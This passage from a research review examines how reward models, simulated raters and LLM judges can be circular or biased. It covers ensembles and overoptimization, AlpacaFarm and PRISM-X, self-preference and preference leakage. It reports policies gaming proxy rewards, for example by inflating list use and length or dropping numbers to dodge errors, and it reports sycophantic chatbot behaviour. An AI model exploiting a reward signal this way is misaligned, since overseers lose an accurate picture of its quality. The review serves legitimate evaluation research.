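The reward models agree with each other more than with people, partly because individual labelers are inconsistent. A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that each pair has one correct answer, that all pairs are equally hard, and that labelers make independent mistakes. Before optimisation, the labelers' agreement with each other implies that each is right about 80% of the time. The reward models' agreement with labelers then implies that the models are right about 76% and 84% of the time. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 68% of pairs, but they agree on 79%. The assumptions are crude, especially equal difficulty, but the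 difference suggests that the two models share many mistakes. The calculation can't show whether this comes from the human labels they both learned from or from their similar pretraining.

### Can several reward models catch each other's errors?

A group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, should be harder to exploit than a single model if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues tested this using a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* as the gold model and much smaller proxies from the Pythia family. The five proxies in each ensemble had the same pretraining and the same labels, and differed only in the random seed for *fine-tuning*, the later stage of training on those labels.

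Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. The plain mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one badly mistaken model can pull the average up. In reinforcement learning, the other two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

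These benefits are large, but all of them were measured with the gold model. If that model and the proxies overrate the same kind of answer, neither the ensemble nor the final score will reveal the problem. As with the *B-Pref* teachers, random label flips don't test for this.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

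All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed once a policy had been optimized towards one of them. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, models that shared its pretraining seed scored those answers higher than models with other seeds did. The gap remained at the largest model size. Shared pretraining clearly inflated the scores, since the architecture and human labels were the same for every model. Even models with different seeds were pretrained on text from the same collection, so the gap probably understates how far a reward model and a person can diverge.

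Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In Reddit summarisation, with the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the optimised summaries beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time when ensemble members differed in pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. An even larger reward model from the same family, trained on the same human preferences, judged which summary was better.

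Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this evaluator shared errors with the models it was checking, so they also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data. It ranked the methods in broadly the same order, but in reinforcement learning it showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as KL rose. Both evaluators scored the same policies, so the related one seems to have missed part of the decline. PaLM 2 has biases of its own, and the policy in one of the two tasks was a small PaLM 2 model, so human ratings could have helped confirm this.

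Some errors appeared in every member of even the more varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to give helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make factual errors. An ensemble detects errors when its members disagree, so it missed these shared errors.

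Arbuzov's formula for correlated judges predicts this limit, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of it for optimised policies. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel out, but a policy optimised against it converges on whatever the members' shared bias rewards.

Coste and colleagues, who used a gold model, got better results than Eisenstein and colleagues, who mention their use of human data as a difference between the studies. The tasks, models and evaluators also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the gold model contributed. It could have helped if a network's preferences are easier for other networks to learn than people's are.

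### A gold model from another family

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of preference data limits what optimisation can achieve, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and was based on Meta's Llama. The proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the policy all came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

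Their answer is that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL allowed. The reasoning starts from the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers should be about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average. The comparisons say nothing about any other answer, so a learner can't expect to do better than this. A similar argument shows that a policy with KL at most K can't gain more than σ√(2K). The allowed KL should therefore grow with log M, because a larger value brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

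Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded, for each proxy, the highest gold score reached by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, while a curve based on √M reached only 0.803. A curve based on log M had an R² of 0.990, too close to √log M to tell which was better for this proxy, but √log M fit better for the two larger ones. With either logarithmic curve, extra data brings diminishing returns, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

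This law is consistent with the earlier curves. Gao and colleagues describe how the gold score rises and then falls as optimization against one proxy increases, while Aouad and colleagues describe how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data.

Using different model families for the gold model and the proxies removes one source of circularity, because they no longer start from closely related pretrained networks. Coste and colleagues' gold model and proxies also came from different projects, and their results showed similar trends to Gao and colleagues'. The rise and fall of the gold score therefore doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-3 models for both roles. But none of these studies compared a related and an unrelated gold model under otherwise equal conditions, so the effect of relatedness on where the gold score peaks is unknown.

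Llama and Qwen3 models are still similar in other ways. Both are large neural networks trained on huge collections of text, which probably overlap, and both may favour long or confident answers. The gold model also still provides the labels and scores the result, as a reward oracle does in robot control. Aouad and colleagues added noisy labels, which changed about a third of the choices, but they generated the noise with the same Bradley-Terry rule that the proxies assume. This repeats the inverse crime. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

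## Language models standing in for human raters: AlpacaFarm and PRISM-X

A gold reward model has to be trained on human ratings before it can replace the raters. With a large language model, researchers can skip that step and ask it which of two answers is better. Two studies each ran the same experiment with simulated raters and with people. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues) compared methods of training on feedback, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of personalising a chatbot. The models in *AlpacaFarm* are long out of date, but the study is still useful for checking conclusions from simulated raters against those from people.

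### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small language model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. Every method that learned from feedback started from the resulting model, SFT 10k. SFT 10k wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and both people and simulated raters chose the better answer in each pair.

Dubois and colleagues hired 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates, choosing those who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This made the human standard slightly less independent of the simulation, though it probably changed little.

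The simulated raters were 13 prompts for three OpenAI models: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for an older model called Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples, and two of them told the model to prefer long or short answers. A program also reversed 25% of the raters' choices at random when they labelled training data, but not when they scored the finished models.

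Four methods went through the whole experiment twice, once with each kind of rater:

- *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the model to earn a high score from a reward model.
- *Best-of-1024* is best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers.
- *Expert iteration* fine-tunes the model on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling.
- *Binary FeedME* fine-tunes the model on the preferred answer in each pair, without a reward model.

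The table gives each system's win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. For the four feedback methods, the same kind of rater supplied both the training labels and the score. In the remaining rows, both kinds of rater scored the same model.

| System | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
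| SFT 10k (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT 52k (more example answers) | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, not fine-tuned | 11.3% | 6.5% |

### What carried over to people

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 means the same order. It falls to 0.94 without the last four systems, which Dubois and colleagues did not train. Including those four makes a high correlation easier to get, because almost any competent rater would put GPT-4 first and a model not trained to follow instructions last.

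Only four of the other six systems learned from feedback, and they ranked in the same order in both experiments. A random ordering would match one time in 24, so this is fairly good evidence that the simulation can rank methods. But the simulated scores of PPO and best-of-1024 differ by only 1.8 points, and each has a standard error of about that size, so a rerun of the simulation could easily have swapped them.

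The simulation results also affected which methods Dubois and colleagues tested with human feedback. They left out two others, Quark and binary reward conditioning, because both did poorly during development. If the simulated raters had wrongly rejected a good method, this comparison would have missed the error.

The best settings didn't transfer from simulated to human feedback as well as the ranking of methods did. For PPO, Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty ten times larger with human feedback than with simulated feedback. They warn that the simulator is better suited to choosing a method than to tuning it.

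Simulated raters' absolute scores didn't match people's either. Compared with people, simulated raters gave SFT 10k a win rate almost 8 points lower and ChatGPT a win rate more than 8 points higher. They put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, whereas people put PPO 2.2 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues attribute PPO's surprising lead among human raters mainly to their instruction that ChatGPT keep its answers short, since both kinds of rater prefer longer ones. They also found that simulated raters favour answers from the model that powers them, which may have helped ChatGPT. This bias should matter less in comparisons among the four feedback methods, because they all started from the same model and data.

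### Why the most accurate rater can mislead

The 13 simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of comparisons, nearly as often as another person did (66%). One of them, a GPT-4 prompt, agreed more often on its own (68%), but Dubois and colleagues found that using a single GPT-4 rater made the simulation less realistic.

(The 68% belongs to the best single prompt. For the GPT-4 rater in the next experiment, the paper gives 65% in one place and describes its agreement as higher than the group's in another. It was apparently no less accurate than the group.)

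AlpacaFarm ran PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with labels from people, from the 13 noisy simulated raters and from the single GPT-4 rater. In each case, the kind of rater that supplied the labels also scored the results as optimisation increased. Overoptimisation eventually lowered win rates with people and with the noisy group, but with GPT-4 alone they kept rising, and best-of-1024 far outperformed PPO. A researcher who trusted the single GPT-4 rater would have chosen the wrong method and optimised it too heavily.

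The GPT-4 rater gave misleading results because its ratings were too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single rating differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of ratings | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 rater | 10% |
| 13 simulated raters, no reversals | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of choices reversed | 43% |

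Consistent labels are easy to learn from. A reward model trained on them makes fewer mistakes, so the learner has less to exploit. The effect of random reversals is easy to calculate. Suppose a rater prefers answer A with probability p, and a program reverses a share f of the choices. The probability that the final label favours A is

p′ = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f = 0.25, a 90% preference becomes 70% and a 60% preference becomes 55%. The same answer is still preferred on average, but the distance from 50% is halved, so the reward model needs roughly four times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. With only 10,000 pairs to learn from, the reward model makes more mistakes, and a search through 1,024 answers will often find one that it overrates.

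A rater's agreement with people therefore doesn't show how hard its labels are to learn from. Heavy optimisation can then look safe, as it can with noiseless gold labels, even if the rater shares no errors with the learner.

Further tests showed that the overoptimization came mainly from the random reversals, not the variety of prompts. The single GPT-4 rater produced it once a program reversed 25% of its choices, while the 13 raters without reversals did not. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of choices, and picked 25% because it was the smallest rate that produced overoptimization. Since they tuned the noise to produce the effect, its appearance isn't independent evidence that the simulation works, and the match between the simulated and human rankings of the methods is stronger evidence.

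As with the *B-Pref* teachers, randomly reversing some of the simulated raters' choices does not remove their systematic differences from human raters. The majority of four simulated raters disagreed with the majority of four people on 38% of comparisons, though some of this disagreement comes from chance variation in the human majority.

Newer language models can be just as uniform. *TaP* (2025) found that language-model raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. *DxHF* (2025) adds variation in a more plausible way than reversing a fixed share of choices. A language model scores each of two texts from 0 to 1, and a choice rule with adjustable consistency, like the one in *B-Pref*, uses the scores to choose between them. Mistakes are therefore more common when the scores are close.

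### A simulated gain that people did not see

PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when simulated raters did the scoring. Dubois and colleagues also asked people to rate a PPO model trained on simulated labels, and it did no better than the model it started from.

| Model | Source of training labels | Win rate, simulated raters | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT 10k | None | 36.7% | 44% |
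| PPO | 13 simulated raters with noise | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO | Single GPT-4 rater | – | 50% |
| PPO | People | – | 55% |

The 46.8% and the 43% probably describe the same PPO model, but the paper doesn't say which training step the 46.8% came from. The model that people rated came from step 40, and the paper describes it as its best simulation-trained model. However, the average answer length the paper reports for PPO matches a model from step 20. If the models differ, the additional training could explain part of the contrast.

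Dubois and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off. A simulator that copies people's inconsistency also reproduces the overoptimization that human labels cause, so it trains worse models. They recommend the noisy raters for comparing methods before retraining the best one on human labels. For training a model that people will use directly, they recommend a single consistent rater, though PPO trained this way was still 5 points behind PPO trained on human labels.

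This explanation seems incomplete. Noisy labels produce a worse reward model, which should reduce the gain no matter who scores the result. Yet the gain was still 10 points when the simulated raters did the scoring without reversals. If both scores describe the same model, it must have learned something that these raters score highly and people don't. That would make the result circular, because the same 13 raters both trained the model and scored it.

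It is unclear what the learner picked up. A preference for length is an unlikely explanation, since people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. In one of the paper's examples, which asks who made Berlin, the PPO model trained on simulated labels invented a Roman conquest and a Roman name, "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels gave a more accurate history, though it described Bismarck as a mayor. Perhaps the simulated raters penalized invented detail less than people did, but one example can't establish this.

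We also don't know why training on the single GPT-4 rater's labels produced a better model. Using only this rater removed the random reversals, but it also removed the ChatGPT and Davinci003 raters, whose preferences may have been further from people's. Having people rate a PPO model trained on GPT-4's labels with 25% of them reversed would help separate these explanations.

The ranking of methods could carry over from simulated raters to people even though the gain did not, because each experiment scored the methods by the preferences it had trained them on. PPO was the best at satisfying whoever supplied the labels, which can be true even if simulated raters and people want different things. A simulated ranking can therefore help a researcher choose a training method, but the model trained in the simulation may be no better for people.

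### People and their simulated twins

*PRISM-X* tested chatbots on the people whose preferences had shaped them. In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to compare four models:

- *Base* is an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters.
- *Pooled fine-tuning* trains that model on the PRISM preferences of everyone together.
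- *Personal fine-tuning* does the same, but also learns a short code for each user, which the model receives along with the user's message.
- *Prompting* gives a Llama model a written description of the user.

Each person took part in up to four sessions, covering their values, a controversial issue, their emotional wellbeing and a subject of their choice. In each session they talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. Overall, people put personal fine-tuning first, pooled fine-tuning a close second, Base third and prompting last.

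Kirk and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to play each participant. Each simulated twin received the person's demographic details, values and stated preferences about AI. In one condition, the twin read the person's four conversations from a session and ranked the models. In the other, the twin held its own conversations on the same subject before ranking the models. The second condition is harder, but closer to how researchers would use a simulator when they have no human conversations to show it.

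### Accurate on average, weak on individuals

To summarise the rankings, Kirk and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry rule to more than two options. It gives each model j a positive worth λ_j, and

P(j ranked first) = λ_j / Σ_k λ_k.

In people's rankings, personal fine-tuning had a worth of 0.31, pooled fine-tuning 0.30, Base 0.22 and prompting 0.17. The twins' worths correlated with these at 0.99 when the twins read human conversations and 0.98 when they had their own conversations. The twins that read human conversations reversed the top two models, but people barely separated them either.

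For individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If two rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, then

τ = (C − D) / 6.

Identical rankings score 1, opposite ones score −1, and random guessing averages 0. As a benchmark for the twins, Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the 0–100 ratings that person gave in the same session.

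| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Even the better twins were much closer to guessing than to the person's own consistency. That benchmark is fairest for the twins that read the same conversations as the person. The others judged different conversations, and the person might also have ranked the models differently after talking to them again.

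The twins look weaker still when compared with a program that ignores the individual and always returns the overall human order, with personal fine-tuning first and prompting last. Based on the worths above, this program would order about 59% of pairs correctly, for a τ of about 0.18, and name the right favourite about 31% of the time. The twins that held their own conversations had a lower τ and almost the same success with favourites, and the twins that read human conversations did only a little better. The fixed order has an unfair advantage because it comes from the human results, but the comparison shows how little the twins' predictions depended on knowing the individual.

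The average rankings can still be accurate even when a twin's ranking differs from that of the person it simulates. Kirk and colleagues matched 1,855 human rankings with simulated ones, and errors that don't favour any particular model cancel out over that many rankings.

Cancelling helps a developer find out which of several chatbots most people prefer, but not whether a personalised chatbot suits its user. On average, people rated personal fine-tuning only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than pooled fine-tuning, and their first-place choices didn't reliably separate the two. A simulation with so little information about individuals is unlikely to measure such a small benefit, yet Kirk and colleagues note that public research usually tests personalisation with simulated users.

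### Position bias

Part of the twins' inaccuracy came from the order in which they saw the models. The order was random, so each position should have received about 25% of first places.

| Position of the model | People | Twins reading human conversations | Twins holding their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

People slightly favoured the last position, whereas the twins strongly favoured the first, although they were instructed to ignore the order. The simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm* also favoured the answer they saw first. Both studies randomised the order, so the bias doesn't favour any one method on average, but it still makes individual rankings less accurate. A researcher who always listed a new method first could give it a large advantage unrelated to its quality.

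This bias is infidelity rather than circularity, because a chatbot doesn't gain from it by resembling GPT-4o. The twins' preferences about the text itself were closer to people's. Twins and people both favoured longer and more specific answers, and they rewarded *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement) to a similar degree.

### Different topics and different conversations

The twins also talked about different things than people did. They preferred familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Some subjects came up only with people, including abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and events too recent for GPT-4o's training data. The twins' conversations were also much more alike than people's, especially on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. A chatbot could therefore do well with hundreds of twins without facing many of the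 problems real users would bring.

Kirk and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to score the behaviour of both sides of each conversation from 1 to 10. People averaged 1.2 for sycophancy towards the chatbot, and the twins averaged 3.4. For naturalness, people scored 7.3 and the twins 2.3, because people wrote short, informal messages while the twins wrote polished, wordy ones. The twins' naturalness scores are less reliable, since they varied more when GPT-5.4 repeated the scoring, but the gap is large.

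With twins, the chatbots were more sycophantic, gave more specific answers and took positions more readily. So the simulation changed the outputs being judged. That can't happen in *AlpacaFarm*, where the rater compares two finished answers.

To see how each side of the conversation influenced the other, Kirk and colleagues tested whether one side's score on a turn predicted the other side's next score, controlling for the other side's previous score. They ran this test for the two fine-tuned models, in conversations with at least three user messages.

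| Effect of a one-point rise | With people | With twins |
|---|---|---|
| User's sycophancy on the chatbot's | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Chatbot's sycophancy on the user's | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| User's relationship-seeking on the chatbot's | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Chatbot's relationship-seeking on the user's | +0.07 | −0.02 (not significant) |

(*Relationship-seeking* means treating the other side as a friend rather than as a tool or a customer.)

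When people talked with the chatbot, each side's flattery encouraged the other's, but when twins replaced the people, the chatbot became slightly less flattering after the user became more so. The effects per turn are small, but two of them reverse direction in simulation. A developer who used these twins to check whether a chatbot and its user might draw each other into flattery or emotional attachment could conclude that the chatbot corrects a tendency that, with people, reinforces itself.

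### Did GPT-4o favour its own work?

*PRISM-X* also offers a limited test for circularity, because one of the four methods used GPT-4o. For about half the participants, the prompting method's description of the person included a GPT-4o summary of their preferences and past conversations. The twins were also GPT-4o, and had much of the same information about the person. If they favoured chatbots that were given GPT-4o summaries, prompting should have done better with twins than with people.

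The results are evidence against a strong circular effect from the summaries, though they can't rule out a small one. Both main groups of twins ranked prompting last, as people did. In a third condition, where twins began with the person's real opening message, prompting moved above Base, but the twins' results still correlated with people's at 0.95.

The test is weak because GPT-4o contributed so indirectly. The prompting models for the other half of the participants received only demographic details, and Llama wrote every reply. The twins never compared text by GPT-4o with text by another model, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o favours its own writing.

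Answer length could also have hidden some favouritism. Opening replies averaged 262 characters for prompting, 306 for Base and 355 for the fine-tuned models, and both people and twins preferred longer answers. A better test would compare GPT-4o summaries with an unrelated model's, keep the replies equally long, and check whether the GPT-4o summaries had a larger advantage with twins than with people.

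### Rankings based on four methods

Both studies base the claim that simulation recovers human rankings on only four methods. In *PRISM-X*, people hardly distinguished the top two, so a simulation could match their ranking by putting those two above Base and Base above prompting. A random order would do this one time in twelve. The high correlations add little evidence, because with only four points, even the condition that misplaced prompting reached 0.95.

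With so few methods to compare, a rater with one simple preference can also rank them correctly. In *PRISM-X*, a rater who always chose the longer opening reply would tend to favour the fine-tuned models, then Base, then prompting. Length matters in *AlpacaFarm* too, where PPO models trained on human labels wrote answers more than twice as long as the starting model's. Simulated raters may therefore rank these methods correctly but be poor judges of methods whose answers are equally long and differ in accuracy or reasoning.

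A smaller check in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) has similar limits. Human and automatic judges agreed on which training method was better in all six comparisons, but three of these were against models trained on random labels, which any useful method should beat. The paper estimates that repeating the full automatic evaluation with human judges would take about 20,000 judgements.

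Human rankings can be fragile as well. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbot answers, swapped the top two models. Rankings from language-model judges were not consistently more or less fragile. When two methods are nearly tied, a mismatch between simulated and human rankings is therefore weak evidence against the simulator. The reversal of SFT 10k and SFT 52k in *AlpacaFarm* is probably an example, since their human scores differed by only 3.6 points, with a standard error of 1.7 on each.

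## Judges related to the models they judge

Some studies test for circularity more directly than *PRISM-X* did, by varying how the judge is related to the model it judges. They cover four relations:

- *Same model*: the judge scores its own answers.
- *Student*: the judge scores a model that learned from the judge's text or choices.
- *Same family*: the judge and the other model are versions of one developer's system, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.
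- *Different families*: the two models have no known connection but make similar mistakes.

### Models judging their own answers

A model shows *self-preference* when it favours its own outputs over those of other models or people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, measured it with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. It then compared its own summary with another, both unlabelled, and either chose the better one or tried to identify the one it had written. The judges saw each pair in both orders, because the order often changed their choice (25% of the time for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2).

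GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to favour their own summaries. They also recognised their own summaries better than chance, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time, and across the trained models self-preference rose in line with recognition. In a separate test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

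The study had no independent measure of quality, so it has only indirect evidence that the judges were wrong to favour their own summaries. If GPT-4's summaries were better than GPT-3.5's and both judges recognised this, GPT-4 might choose its own 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 its own 30%, which adds up to 100%. The actual totals were above 100%, so the judges disagreed, each favouring its own summaries. At least one of them must have departed from what people would say, but we can't tell from the totals which one or by how much.

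### Does the judge's own answer deserve to win?

A fair judge would also favour a strong model, because it writes better answers. Questions with checkable answers can separate merit from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are right. But when strong models were wrong, they chose their own answer more often than weaker models did when they were wrong, especially in mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

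Even a vote for one's own wrong answer may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer.
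2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Only the difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, leaving 10.4%. Judges differed widely, as these examples show.

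| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own weaker summary than another model's, which reverses the original result. But this finding is based on only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were weaker. Roytburg and colleagues used language models to label quality in all the open-ended tasks, so their firmest results come from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Self-preference nearly vanished in mathematics, but on MMLU it remained statistically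 significant for seven of eleven judges.

The remaining preference was often larger in bigger models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

The revised figure is good evidence that most measured self-preference isn't caused by the answers being the judge's own, but circularity also includes errors that judges share with learners. Suppose a judge and two learners all make the same algebra mistake. The judge accepts the wrong answer from both learners and from itself, so the subtraction gives zero, even though both learners' scores are too high. Some of the 89.6% is probably harmless noise from judges that were guessing, but some could be shared error, and the control can't separate the two.

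Being told who wrote an answer can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style couldn't affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, though it can't remove a preference for the style of the text itself.

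### Students of the judge

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge that scores a smaller model is related to the model that wrote its training examples. The smaller model picks up habits from those examples that the judge happens to favor, which inflates its scores. They call this inflation *preference leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the copies against each other. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i, and let A be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The student's advantage with its own teacher is

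(W(i, i) − A) / A,

and the leakage score averages this advantage over the two students being compared. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

This design deals with the objection about quality without measuring quality. Both judges score the same answers, so a student that is simply better should do well with both.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then varied how the judges were related to the models that wrote the training text.

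| Judge's relation to the writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer is the judge's student, same prompts as before | 19.3% |
| Writer is the judge's student, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The score falls as the relation becomes more distant, as circularity predicts. Passing the preferences through a second generation hardly weakened them. The cause of the low score in the last row is less certain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker judge, and noisier choices would also lower the score by pulling the win rates towards 50%.

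The form of the teaching mattered even more. In another condition, the large models only chose between two existing answers, and the students learned from those choices. This is much closer to simulated human feedback, and the score was only 5.2%. Choices may carry less of a judge's style than its own text does, or this training may have changed the students less. So the 23.6% shouldn't be used to estimate inflation in experiments where the simulated overseer supplies only preferences.

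Leakage doesn't seem to depend on judges recognising their students. The judges identified their own students' answers about as often as they would by guessing. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can therefore favour its student's style without identifying the student, and hiding names wouldn't prevent this.

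The leakage score measures only disagreement between two judges, so if both like the same habits and pass them on to their students, the score will be zero however much they inflate the results. This could explain why the score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero with both small models that Li and colleagues trained (−0.1% and 1.7%), although each of these judges had a high score when paired with Gemini. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judge each other's students fairly.

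Human labels could settle this, but Li and colleagues used them mainly to test remedies. On comparisons that people had already judged, GPT-4's mistakes favoured its students over other models by 17.8 percentage points. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this to 7.3 points, while telling it to avoid bias didn't help. Without an unrelated judge on the same comparisons, we can't tell how much of the 17.8 points came from GPT-4's relationship to its students. Other judges might also have overrated these students, for instance because the students wrote longer answers.

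### Similar errors in different families

Models from different developers can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Unlike overall agreement, this measure doesn't rise just because both models answer correctly.

| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
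|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features go with this agreement. On Helm, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. By their estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture another 7.6, both more than the 5 points from the same rise in accuracy. Using a judge from a different company therefore removes some shared error, but two strong models from different companies may still make many of the same errors.

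(The name can also conceal a relationship. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.)

Some of this agreement may have causes that are not specific to language models. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also tempting enough that many people would choose them.

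To find out how shared errors affect scores, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge makes two kinds of mistake. It gives credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and denies credit when the other model is right and the judge is wrong. So

inflation = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, other model right).

Suppose the judge gets 20% of questions wrong, and a weaker model gets three-quarters of those wrong too, so both are wrong on 15% of all questions. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge gives undeserved credit on 9% of questions. It also denies deserved credit on the 5% that only the judge gets wrong, so the model's score is 4 points too high. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, as chance would predict on four-option questions, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out,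 so all of the inflation in this example comes from correlated errors.

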